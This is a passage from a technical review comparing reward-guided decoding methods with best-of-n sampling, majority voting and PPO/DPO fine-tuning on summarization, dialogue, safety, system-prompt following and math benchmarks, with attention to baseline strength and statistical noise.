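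This noise explains only part of the gap between best-of-64's ideal win rate of 98.5% and the 68% that Nakano and colleagues measured with human judges. With a perfect reward model, best-of-64 would have won about 84% of comparisons judged by these noisy raters. On these rough assumptions, the reward model's errors account for the remaining 16 points.

Raters can also make the same mistakes as each other. Gao and colleagues point out that raters may choose a response that only appears to do what they want, an error their gold-model experiment can't capture. More raters would average out random disagreement, but not a shared preference for answers that look right.

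## Do the rankings hold across tasks, base models and reward models?

Besides their judges, these studies differ in their tasks, base models and scorers, any of which could explain why two studies rank the same methods differently. Running one method on several tasks is the simplest way to find out how far its rank depends on the setting. Rashid and colleagues did this in 2024 with PARGS, their first guided decoder, and its rank changed a lot.

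### PARGS on four tasks

PARGS trains its reward model on partial responses. For each preference pair, the training code cuts both responses to the same length and treats the opening of the preferred response as the better one.

The base model was GPT2-large (about 0.7 billion parameters) for TL;DR summaries, Llama 2 7B for HH dialogue, and Zephyr-7B for UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The table shows each method's average reward over 100 responses, and compute was not equalized across methods. The scores come from a different reward model than the one that guides PARGS.

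| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

PARGS has a higher reward than both older guided methods on all three tasks, though on dialogue, only its lead over ordinary sampling is statistically significant. How it compares with the other methods depends on the task. On summaries, PARGS is about level with PPO, slightly ahead of best-of-10 and far ahead of DPO. On dialogue, it is slightly behind DPO and a point behind best-of-10. On general instructions, best-of-10 leads by almost a point, while DPO does worse than the untuned model.

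Reward scales differ between tasks, so each method's gain over ordinary sampling is easier to compare as a share of best-of-10's gain. For PARGS, the share is 107% on summaries, 34% on dialogue and 29% on general instructions. For DPO, it is 40% on both summaries and dialogue, so DPO overtook PARGS on dialogue because PARGS did worse there. These shares are rough, since some of the averages have standard errors of about 0.3 points.

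GPT-4's judgments show much the same pattern. On summaries, PARGS won 55% of comparisons with best-of-10, 56% with PPO and 59% with DPO. On dialogue, it won 36% against best-of-10 (11% ties) and only 27% against DPO (14% ties). On general instructions, it won 29% against best-of-10 (19% ties) but 65% against DPO. Human raters also preferred PARGS to DPO on general instructions, though in only 20 comparisons.

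Rashid and colleagues don't say whether best-of-10 chose its responses with the same reward model that later scored them. If it did, its rewards are inflated. But best-of-10 also did better in GPT-4 evaluations on dialogue and general instructions, so its lead on those tasks is probably real.

The fourth task was English-to-German translation, with Gemma 2B as both the base model and the starting point for the reward model. Each preference pair consisted of a translation and a corrected version of it. The metric was BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation. Choosing the base model's most likely token at each step scored 31.7, ARGS scored 29.4, and a version of PARGS that always picks the top-scoring token scored 33.2. The reported margins of error are about 3.5 points, so either method's difference from the base model could be due to chance. The test did not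 include best-of-n or a fine-tuned model.

The difference between ARGS and PARGS fits the theory that a reward model trained on complete responses can score unfinished ones arbitrarily. Rashid and colleagues tested this theory by asking two human raters to choose the more promising summary in each pair, where the summaries were either complete or cut off at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. A reward model trained on complete summaries agreed with the raters on 80% of the complete pairs but only 43% to 50% of the unfinished ones, no better than guessing. This evidence is thin, with about 10 pairs at each length. The scores for unfinished responses can't be entirely arbitrary, because ARGS relies on them and still achieved 73% of best-of-10's gain on summaries.

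### Narrower goals

In summarization, dialogue and general instruction following, the goal is overall quality, which is hard to judge halfway through a response. Token-level guidance may have an advantage when the goal is narrower. A few words can be enough to show that a response is becoming unsafe or ignoring an instruction, and changing those words may fix the response.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, built a safety method around this idea. Their value function estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. Instead of adjusting every token's probability, value-filtered decoding forbids tokens whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged:

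q(z | x, text so far) ∝ p(z | x, text so far) if V(x, text so far + z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

With exact values, this filter never makes the model less safe on average. Einbinder and colleagues also limit how often it interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. If the base model has the same chance s of a safe response on every prompt, the filter disturbs at most this share of the safe responses:

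c/(1 − c) · (1 − s)/s

For example, with s = 90% and c = 0.3, the limit is 4.8%. Accurate forecasts rarely fall that low before a good outcome. Learned values are not exact, so the researchers set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses.

Einbinder and colleagues used the same value estimates for ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, so only the decoding rule differed. The estimates came from a three-layer network that takes the base model's hidden state as input. The base models were Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B. This table from their robustness test shows the share of harmless responses on three datasets.

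| Dataset | Base model | Controlled Decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study, which the researchers chose to make the two methods' value constraints similar. A stronger setting might have been safer, so the comparison across settings is more informative. In that comparison, the value filter stayed closest to the base model's responses at a given level of safety, and it balanced safety and helpfulness as well as or better than the other guided methods. Those methods intervened more often and somewhat degraded responses that were already safe. The same Llama model labeled the training data and judged the results, which probably inflates the safety gains of all the guided methods.

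The main experiments don't include best-of-n, PPO or DPO. Best-of-2 would be an obvious baseline. If each response on HH independently had an 84% chance of being safe, a perfect safety scorer choosing between two would return a safe one 97% of the time. If the base model instead always gave unsafe responses to the same 16% of prompts, a second sample would not help. The actual case is between these two, so it's unclear whether the value filter outperforms best-of-2.

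Following a system prompt is another narrow goal. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, such as a persona, a format or a safety rule. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, keep the base model frozen and choose among its 10 likeliest tokens by the total of three scores:

base score + 0.05 · learned reward + 2 · contrast

The base score is the token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. The contrast, which needs no training, is the token's logit with the real system prompt minus its logit with a neutral one, so it favors tokens that the system prompt makes more likely. The learned reward comes from a small network that takes the base model's hidden states and the system prompt as separate inputs.

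Kim and colleagues compared SyRuP with other methods on three base models and trained all the reward models on 65,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o mini rated the responses from 1 to 5 on Multifaceted-Bench, a set of instructions with varied system prompts.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| ARGS | 3.19 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Best-of-n | 3.60 | 3.92 | 4.04 |
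| GenARM | 3.74 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
| SyRuP | 3.95 | 4.23 | 4.32 |

SyRuP and GenARM beat best-of-n on all three base models, the reverse of PARGS's results on dialogue and general instructions. On the Qwen model, SyRuP's contrast term alone scored 3.68, while its learned reward alone scored 3.43, below best-of-n, so SyRuP's lead doesn't come mainly from the learned reward. GenARM has no contrast term, so it is better evidence for learned guidance. Per token, SyRuP took 2.2 times as long as ordinary decoding, GenARM 2.8 times and ARGS 5.1 times.

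The order was less stable on IFEval, a benchmark that uses software to check whether responses follow explicit instructions. Kim and colleagues reused the same trained scorer and settings for SyRuP. GenARM beat best-of-n by about three points on the Qwen and 8B Llama models but lost by two points on the 3B Llama model, where a search method called DeAL came first. On the Qwen model, SyRuP scored 41.19% and GenARM 41.00%, a difference of one prompt out of about 540.

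SyRuP had a much clearer lead when the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt over several turns. On the Qwen model, it followed the rules on 25.0% of prompts, compared with 9.6% for GenARM and 6.5% for the base model. The contrast term probably helps because it directly strengthens the system prompt's influence. The study's main results include no PPO or DPO model, so they don't show whether training could achieve the same thing.

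### Moving a scorer to another base model

A value function is specific to the base model that finishes the response, so even a perfect one can become wrong with a different base model. In the paper-acceptance example, the opening "Probably" has a value of 0.57. If a new base model followed it with "yes" half the time, its true value would be 1, the same as for "Hopefully". The old value function would still steer decoding away from "Probably".

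Rashid and colleagues argue that Controlled Decoding's value function needs retraining for each new base model, whereas a reward model trained on preference data can work with any of them. But Mudgal and colleagues had already trained the value function for PaLM 2-XXS and used it without retraining on two larger models, PaLM 2-S for response length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases it performed about as well as best-of-n, the strongest baseline.

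This is encouraging because the same scorer did worse than best-of-n on helpfulness with the original base model. However, all three models belong to one family, and the scorer's predictions might be worse for a less similar model that continues text differently. Mudgal and colleagues also don't distinguish token-level guidance from blockwise selection when they discuss the result, although blockwise selection had worked much better on helpfulness. They left out PPO, DPO and IPO because each would have needed a new training run.

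The small scorers in Einbinder et al. and Kim et al. take little compute to run, but they can't be reused across base models as easily because they read hidden states, which have different meanings in each model. Kim et al. trained a new scorer for each of their three base models.

### The rankings side by side

The table lists the methods in each experiment from best to worst. "Guidance" means the study's own token-level method. Mudgal and colleagues rank the methods at equal KL divergence.

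| Study | Task | Base model | Scorer | Evaluator | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues (PARGS) | Summaries, TL;DR | GPT2-large, 0.7B | 0.3B | Separate reward model | PPO, guidance, best-of-10, DPO |
| Rashid and colleagues (FaRMA) | Summaries, TL;DR | Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | Separate reward model | DPO, guidance and PPO level |
| Han and colleagues | Summaries, SEAHORSE | LLaMA 7B | 7B | GPT-4 | Best-of-128 and guidance level, then PPO |
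| Rashid and colleagues (PARGS) | Dialogue, HH | Llama 2 7B | 0.3B | Separate reward model | Best-of-10, DPO, guidance |
| Rashid and colleagues (FaRMA) | Dialogue, HH | Pythia 2.8B | 2.8B | Separate reward model | PPO, guidance, DPO |
| Han and colleagues | Dialogue, HH | Llama 2 7B | 7B | GPT-4 | Guidance, best-of-128, then DPO and PPO |
| Mudgal and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-L | Best-of-n, blockwise selection, guidance, fine-tuning |
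| Mudgal and colleagues | Response length | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-XXS | Exact count | Best-of-n and blockwise selection level, guidance, fine-tuning |
| Rashid and colleagues (PARGS) | General instructions | Zephyr-7B | 1.3B | Separate reward model | Best-of-10, guidance, DPO |
| Kim and colleagues | System prompts | 1.5B, 3B and 8B | Small network on hidden states | GPT-4o mini | Guidance, best-of-n |
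| Einbinder and colleagues | Safety | Three models | Small network on hidden states | Llama 3.1 8B | Value filter, other guided methods |

Best-of-n comes first or ties for first in most of the experiments that include it, although it often uses more compute than guidance. The order of guidance and fine-tuning is much less consistent. On the HH dataset, guidance clearly beats DPO in one study, loses to it in another and is about level with it in a third, so the dataset alone can't explain the order.

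### Why the order changes

In a rare comparison where only the reward changes, Han and colleagues tested three qualities of a summary separately. Guidance beat PPO 64.8% of the time for attribution, 59.3% for main ideas and 56.2% for conciseness. Its win rate against best-of-128 stayed between 48.3% and 49.7%, so the choice of reward considerably affected the comparison with PPO but hardly affected the one with best-of-n.

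Some experiments suggest that the size of the scorer also matters. PARGS's scorer was about 43% of the size of the base model on summaries, 5% on dialogue and 19% on general instructions, and PARGS did best where the scorer was relatively largest. Size can't be the only factor, since PARGS achieved no larger a share of best-of-10's gain with the 19% scorer than with the 5% one. Han and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by changing only the value function, from 7 billion parameters to 1 billion. The win rate over the base model was 68% with the smaller one, compared with 80.3% with the larger one in the main experiment, though the guidance strength may have differed. Halving the size of FaRMA's scorer also reduced FaRMA's reward on dialogue.

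However, parameter counts are an imperfect guide, because a small network that reads hidden states uses what a much larger base model has already computed, whereas the 0.3-billion-parameter scorer in PARGS has to process the text on its own.

The way the researchers trained and tuned the scorer can also change the ranking. On summaries, PARGS's reward was 1.64 when its training data had equal numbers of partial and complete responses, and 2.36 when it had twice as many partial ones. The smaller dataset would have put it well below best-of-10. Guidance strength mattered even more. In a separate test on summaries with 10 candidate tokens, the reward rose from −0.02 at a strength of 0.5 to 3.88 at 1.5, then fell to 2.65 at 2.5. These scores are evidently not comparable with those in the main test, but the spread is wide enough that a poorly chosen strength could easily lower guidance's rank.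 The researchers ran this test only on summaries, so weaker tuning may explain some of PARGS's poor results on the other tasks.

Guidance might also have an advantage with a weak base model, because none of the model's complete responses may be good enough for best-of-n to select. This would fit PARGS's success with GPT2-large. The results of Kim and colleagues are a partial test, and they show little effect. SyRuP's lead over best-of-n shrank only from 0.35 points with the weakest base model to 0.28 with the strongest. Its gain over the base model fell from 0.70 to 0.41 points, but stronger models also had less room to improve on a five-point scale. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gain was 40%, 35% and 38% for the three models, from weakest to strongest. All three are instruction-tuned, so the result may not extend to a model as weak as GPT2-large.

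The effect of noise in the preference data is mostly conjecture. Mudgal and colleagues attribute their scorers' low accuracy on HH to noise, but they didn't vary the amount of it. Suppose that one opening leads to a better response than another 70% of the time. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the first opening will appear better in only 60% of comparisons, and the gap between the two openings' learned scores will fall from 0.85 to 0.41. A higher guidance strength could make up for smaller gaps if the scores were otherwise accurate, but scores learned from limited data also contain random errors, which become larger relative to the gaps.

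Einbinder and colleagues tested a different kind of noise by adding random errors to the value estimates at every step of decoding. Even when the errors were twice as large as the usual variation in the estimates, Controlled Decoding's share of harmless responses on HH fell only from 90.5% to 89.0%, and the value filter's share didn't fall. Random errors probably largely cancel out over a response. Wrong labels can do more harm because a scorer that has learned to overrate flattery, for example, will make the same mistake at every step. Controlled Decoding's weak setting also limited the damage, because at λ = 0.2, accurate values between 0 and 1 can raise one token's probability relative to another's by at most 22%.

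Response length is the least tested explanation. Guidance makes a decision at every token, so a longer response gives the scorer more chances to make an error, which would help to explain why PARGS did better on short summaries than on open-ended instructions. Length may also affect how the evaluators rate the fine-tuned models. In one UltraFeedback example, about how the Monkey King fought a vampire, the DPO model gave a single sentence that added little to the question, while PARGS wrote three sentences of plot. If the DPO model was usually that brief, its low scores on general instructions may reflect the length of its answers more than how guidance compares with fine-tuning.

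## What happens on tasks with checkable answers?

Math problems remove most of the doubt about evaluators because software can grade a response by comparing its final answer with the correct one. The grade doesn't depend on a reward model, a language-model judge or a human rater. A learned scorer may still choose the response, but if selection starts to favor responses that the scorer overrates, accuracy falls, as it did for best-of-n on GSM8K.

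Checkable answers also give the prefix scorer a clearer task. Researchers can have the base model finish a partial solution, then label the result right or wrong. From these labels, the scorer learns the probability that the base model will succeed from that point. The labels don't have the noise of human preferences. If that noise is what limits guidance in chat, guidance should do better on tasks with checkable answers.

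Tasks with checkable answers are a narrower test, because accuracy doesn't measure tone or helpfulness, or show what to do when raters disagree. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning also gets full marks. Of the methods in the studies below, only Q♯ adjusts single tokens, so only its results are evidence about token-level guidance. The other two methods choose among reasoning steps or among blocks of thousands of tokens.

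### Majority voting

Math has a simple baseline that chat lacks: majority voting, which samples n solutions and returns the most common final answer. Majority voting needs no scorer, so training one to guide decoding has no benefit unless the guided method beats this baseline.

Voting works when wrong answers are scattered. If a model is right 40% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly among six wrong answers, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. If it instead gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will almost always pick that answer.

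A weighted vote adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions answer 12 with scores of 0.3 each, two answer 15 with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and one answers 20 with a score of 0.7. Majority voting returns 12, the weighted vote returns 15, and best-of-n returns 20. Best-of-n picks the solution with the highest score, so one overrated solution can make it return a wrong answer. Unlike voting, it also works on proofs and essays, where no two responses match exactly.

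### Q♯: guiding each token

Q♯, by Zhou and colleagues, guides Llama models with a scorer of about 1 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution right or wrong, and dropped problems where all 16 had the same label. In a second round, the guided model wrote the start of each solution and the base model finished it. This trained the scorer on the kind of text it would rate during guidance, without changing the quantity it had to predict.

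Q♯ uses soft values instead of average rewards. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, both depend only on p, the chance of success after a given token. Average-value guidance multiplies the token's probability by exp(λp), and Q♯ multiplies it by

1 + p · (exp(λ) − 1)

At λ = 10, the setting in most of the experiments, average-value guidance favors a token with a 90% success rate over one with an 80% rate by a factor of 2.7, while Q♯ favors it by a factor of only 1.1. Between tokens with rates of 2% and 1%, the factor is 1.1 for average-value guidance and 2.0 for Q♯. Average-value guidance therefore favors the better token most strongly where the model would probably succeed anyway. Q♯ at this setting is almost the same as multiplying each token's probability by its success rate p, the rule Yang and Klein used in FUDGE in 2021.

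The table compares Q♯ with the base model and with average-value guidance, which both Mudgal et al. and Han et al. use. MATH consists of high-school competition problems, and accuracy is based on one response per problem.

| Base model and test | Base | Average-value guidance | Q♯ | KL, average-value | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
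| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is slightly more accurate in every row, with less than half the KL. With exact values, guidance at λ = 10 could move at most 6.7 nats from the base model on any problem, so errors in the learned values probably account for some of the drift on MATH.

These math results include no PPO or DPO model, but a rough comparison is possible because Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with online DPO and tested it on the same 500 MATH problems. Online DPO gained 11 points, while Q♯ gained 3. Differences in training problems and sampling settings could explain part of the gap, but its size is hard to reconcile with the claim that guidance matches fine-tuning on math.

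Zhou and colleagues tested fine-tuning on an artificial task. The model is given a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node, and it has to write the path to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training taught GPT-2 models to pick a first node at random and follow that path to its end, a shortcut that succeeds one time in five when there are five paths. Further training with REINFORCE (a simpler relative of PPO) or a variant of DPO didn't raise accuracy above the shortcut's level. With the original DPO, accuracy fell to zero on the two harder graph types because training made both the correct and incorrect paths less likely. Q♯ and average-value guidance both came close to 100%.

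The result shows that a scorer can correct an unwanted tendency that remains after fine-tuning. But the task was chosen because it produces such a tendency, and the models were small, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

### Guidance and selection with the same scorer

A Q♯ scorer can also rate finished solutions, so researchers can compare guidance and selection using the same scorer. Zhou and colleagues did this for the two cases below, drawing eight responses per problem from the base model or the guided one.

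| Method | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K: base | Guided | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH: base | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 69.1% | 78.4% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| Best-of-8 | 85.9% | 86.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 85.8% | 88.1% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Weighted vote of 8 | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.2% | 60.6% |

Guidance adds 9 points to a single response on GSM8K but almost nothing to best-of-8. Apparently the scorer can be used during generation or afterwards, and using it at both stages adds little more than using it at one. Guidance still adds 2 to 3 points to majority voting, which doesn't use the scorer.

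The table also favors guidance because it leaves out compute. Q♯ scores the 20 most likely tokens at every step. Zhou and colleagues fit all 20 into one pass by preventing the candidates from influencing each other, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. With a 1-billion-parameter scorer and an 8-billion-parameter base model, each guided response uses as many operations as 3.5 ordinary ones. A weighted vote over unguided responses therefore needs about a third of the operations of a majority vote over guided ones. The weighted vote is slightly more accurate on GSM8K (88.5% against 88.1%) and slightly less accurate on MATH (59.2% against 60.1%).

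A scorer that rates the whole vocabulary at once would remove most of this overhead. In a test on held-out training problems, its accuracy was only about one point lower than the slower design's.

Guidance looks better with a large base model, because the same scorer adds only about 29% to the operations. On MATH, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 60.6% to 63.1% with one response and from 69.0% to 72.5% with a majority vote of eight. The extra compute would be enough to sample about two more responses for the vote, which probably wouldn't add 3.5 points. With Llama 3 70B, the gain was less than a point for one response, and the vote didn't improve.

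### Searching in blocks

Q♯'s base models write short solutions, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) steers in blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of token by token. The average response is about 11,000 tokens long, so the method uses its scorer to choose a block only about three times per response.

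The scorer was trained on 2.5 million labeled examples, made by cutting solutions at random points and having a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model finish them. The roughly 10% of problems on which every attempt failed were discarded, because all-or-nothing rewards leave nothing to learn from when no attempt succeeds.

The search keeps several partial solutions at once. For each, the model writes two possible next blocks, and the software keeps the one with the higher value. A weighted vote over the finished solutions decides the answer. The table shows average accuracy on 120 problems from four high-school competitions held in 2024 and 2025. The models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its R1 reasoning model.

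| Model and budget | One response | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 256 responses | 19.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| 7B, 128 responses | 38.2% | 50.5% | – | 56.4% |
| 14B, 64 responses | 49.8% | 59.6% | – | 61.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the budget for the 45.7% result as 64 responses, but its results table gives 256.)

The comparison has to include majority voting because, in the first row, voting alone provides 20 of the 26 points that search gains over a single response. Scoring the finished solutions adds 3.5 more, and choosing blocks during generation adds the last 2.5, or three problems out of 120. Best-of-n did worse than the weighted vote at every budget. When the search ended with best-of-n instead of a vote, choosing blocks during generation no longer helped.

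Wang and colleagues tested whether the value model was responsible for the gain from search by choosing blocks at random instead, with the same vote at the end. This gave lower accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from more responses finishing within the length limit, since up to half of the 1.5B model's ordinary responses hit that limit and search shortened the average response by 12%.

The budgets are measured in generated responses, not operations. Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model adds well under 1% to the compute used for generation. But by the rule of thumb used earlier, a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer needs about as many operations to read a block as a model of the same size needs to write it, although reading is much faster. With the same number of operations, a majority vote could therefore use about 512 responses from the 1.5B model instead of 256. For the 14B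 model, the scorer adds only about 11% more operations. The weighted vote uses the same scorer on every response, so the 2.5-point lead over it is the fairest estimate of what search contributes.

Finer steering made the results worse. Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on one of the competitions, and 4,096 worked best at all three budgets they tested. They argue that consulting an imperfect value model at every token may cause errors to build up. Mudgal and colleagues found the same pattern in chat with much shorter blocks, but they measured it against KL. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed budget, so a loose KL bound can't explain their result.

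### Drafting steps with a smaller model

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, use a reward model to save time. Their method works on reasoning steps, which end at a blank line. A small draft model writes n versions of the next step, and the software picks one at random, favoring those with a high value of

reward + (1/λ) · log(probability under the large model / probability under the draft model)

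The second term corrects for the use of a draft model by lowering the score of a step that is likely under the small model but unlikely under the large one. At λ = 20, a step with a reward of 0.8 that is e⁶ (about 400) times less likely under the large model than under the small one scores 0.5, which is the threshold. If the chosen step scores lower, the large model writes n versions, and soft best-of-n picks among them. Checking a draft is quick because the large model can compute the probabilities of all the draft's tokens in one pass.

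The tests covered MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, which includes science questions as well as math. The main baseline was soft best-of-n with the large model, also applied one step at a time, whereas most other studies apply best-of-n to whole responses. The times below are in seconds per problem, calculated from the reported time per step and number of steps.

| Draft and large model | n | Draft model alone | Guided Speculative Inference | Large model alone | Time saved |
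|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 4 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 16 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 17% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | 4 | 9.4 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | 16 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 45.1 | 26% |

Guided Speculative Inference was clearly more accurate than soft best-of-n with the draft model. It came close to the large model's accuracy and exceeded it in some settings. With Qwen3 at n = 16, its accuracy was about 3% lower than the large model's in relative terms, a drop equivalent to going from 80% to 77.6%. It accepted 77% to 92% of the draft steps, while an earlier method that accepts drafts based on reward alone accepted 95% to 98% and was little more accurate than the draft model.

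Geuter and colleagues also prove that their sampler, without the threshold, approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. The experiments are far from meeting the conditions for this guarantee. At λ = 20 and with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem requires more than 10^17 drafts per step to ensure a KL divergence of at most one nat from the target, even if the two models are identical. The measured accuracy is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

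This result is about making selection faster, and it gives no reason to prefer guidance to best-of-n on quality. The baselines don't include majority voting, which needs no reward model. The reward model used here had 7 billion parameters and took a significant part of the running time.

### Models already trained by reinforcement learning

The usual way to improve a model's math is now to train it by rewarding answers that are checked and found correct. *ReDiPPO* (2026), which proposes a new version of PPO for this purpose, describes this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a leading approach because correctness is an objective signal that scales. Guided decoding therefore has to improve a model that has already learned from the same signal.

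The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained the 1.5B reasoning model further with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then steered it with a value model trained on its outputs from before PPO. Block search still beat both majority voting and the weighted vote, so the value model could still improve results after PPO training.

Search may improve results less after PPO, though. The trained model did better with a few attempts per problem, but with 32 attempts per problem, the original model solved more problems on two of the four competitions. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO had made the responses less varied.

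The value model may also become less useful as the generator gets stronger. Search beat majority voting by about 6 points with the 1.5B and 7B models but by only 1.4 with the 14B model, which did worse with search on one competition (59.6% against 67.0%). Wang and colleagues think the larger model's reasoning had become too different from the 1.5B model's reasoning, which the value model was trained on. They recommend training a new value model for more capable generators, which would require some of the retraining that guidance is supposed to avoid.

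Training a good value function for long reasoning is difficult. *ReDiPPO* notes that long responses with a reward only at the end can bias PPO's value estimates, and that several recent methods try to correct this. Wang and colleagues avoid one source of bias by training on the outcomes of finished solutions instead of the network's own predictions, but their scorer still has to evaluate a solution thousands of tokens before it ends. In one of their examples, the scorer gave a moderately high score to a block with a serious algebra mistake because the surrounding reasoning was coherent.

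## Were the RLHF baselines strong and the tests large enough?

A guided model can beat a fine-tuned one because guidance works well or because the researchers trained the fine-tuned model badly. People who propose a decoding method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the baselines. Many of the tests are also small, so a narrow lead may be due to chance.

### A minimum standard for the baseline

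Preference training is supposed to improve on the model it starts from. If a fine-tuned baseline scores below the untuned model, something went wrong with the training, the data or the measurement. Beating such a baseline can't show that guidance is better than fine-tuning, because the untuned model beats it too.

The table applies this check to the DPO models that Rashid and colleagues compared with PARGS. The last column is calculated from their reported standard errors, assuming the two sets of 100 responses are independent.

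| Task | Untuned model | DPO | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | −0.11 | 0.81 | +0.92 | 0.38 |
| Dialogue | −1.42 | −0.79 | +0.63 | 0.37 |
| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | −0.18 | −0.57 | −0.39 | 0.15 |

DPO scored 2.6 standard errors below the untuned model on UltraFeedback, so chance is an unlikely explanation. PARGS beat DPO by 0.78 points on this task, and half of that lead comes from DPO scoring below the untuned model.

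The dataset itself is probably not to blame, because Ivison and colleagues got their best DPO and PPO results from UltraFeedback.

DPO may have improved qualities that this reward model doesn't measure, though, so a lower reward doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO on votes collected by Chatbot Arena in 2023 raised their model's instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.8, but cut its safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and its overall average from 56.8 to 54.7. Whether the training appears to have worked therefore depends on which score is used.

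The other evidence on PARGS gives this reading little support. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to the untuned model by 52% to 33% and to DPO by 65% to 28%, which suggests that GPT-4 would also rank DPO below the untuned model. Human raters preferred PARGS to DPO in 12 comparisons and DPO in three, with five ties. DPO did make the responses more varied, since ten answers to the same prompt had a wording overlap score of 0.206, compared with 0.230 for the untuned model.

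Short answers, like the DPO model's one-sentence reply about the Monkey King, might explain these verdicts. But a habit of answering briefly would itself suggest a training problem, since DPO nearly doubled response length in Gui and colleagues' experiments.

A baseline can pass the check and still be weak. On summaries, DPO achieved only 37% of PPO's gain over the untuned model. By comparison, DPO achieved 78% of PPO's gain in Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs and slightly exceeded PPO in the later FaRMA experiments on summaries. The DPO model that lost to PARGS on summaries was therefore probably weak as well.

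Across the two sets of experiments, guidance clearly beat DPO only where DPO did unusually badly. This is partly to be expected, since a weaker baseline is easier to beat, but it means that PARGS's wins over DPO are weak evidence of how guidance compares with competent fine-tuning.

### The baselines for Value Augmented Sampling

Han and colleagues tried many PPO settings on HH dialogue, so they didn't neglect that baseline. But others have trained PPO successfully on the same data. Ivison and colleagues' PPO model improved from 56.8 to 57.9, slightly above DPO's 57.8.

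Both of Han and colleagues' fine-tuned dialogue models seem to pass the minimum check of beating the base model. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, guidance's results against each opponent imply that PPO would beat the base model about 67% of the time and DPO would beat it about 68% of the time. The DPO estimate uses the charted figure.

The DPO result is harder to interpret because the paper's text and chart give different win rates for guidance (55% and 65.25%). The preprint had not been revised by June 2025. A workshop version, *Value Augmented Sampling* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), claims in its abstract to outperform DPO but gives no number there. If 55% is right, DPO would beat the base model about 77% of the time by the same formula, roughly the same as best-of-128, and guidance would have only a small lead over DPO, which uses a twentieth of the compute per response.

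Even the higher figure is imprecise. The chart reports 65.25 ± 4.10% over three random seeds, too few to estimate the spread well, so the 95% confidence interval is wide. If 4.10 is the standard deviation between runs, the interval is about 55% to 75%. If it is the standard error, the interval is about 48% to 83%, which includes 50%, a tie.

### Offline and online DPO

Han and colleagues trained DPO offline, on HH's fixed preference pairs. Mudgal and colleagues instead used online DPO "for a more fair comparison".

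Value Augmented Sampling and Controlled Decoding both train their scorers on responses graded by a reward model. Offline DPO doesn't use those grades, and it trains on responses that other models wrote. If guided decoding beats offline DPO, the cause could be the decoding rule or the better training signal. Online DPO and PPO use the same reward signal as guided decoding, so comparing against them isolates the effect of changing the weights. An alternative that needs less compute is to have the base model write responses, grade them once, and train DPO on the resulting pairs.

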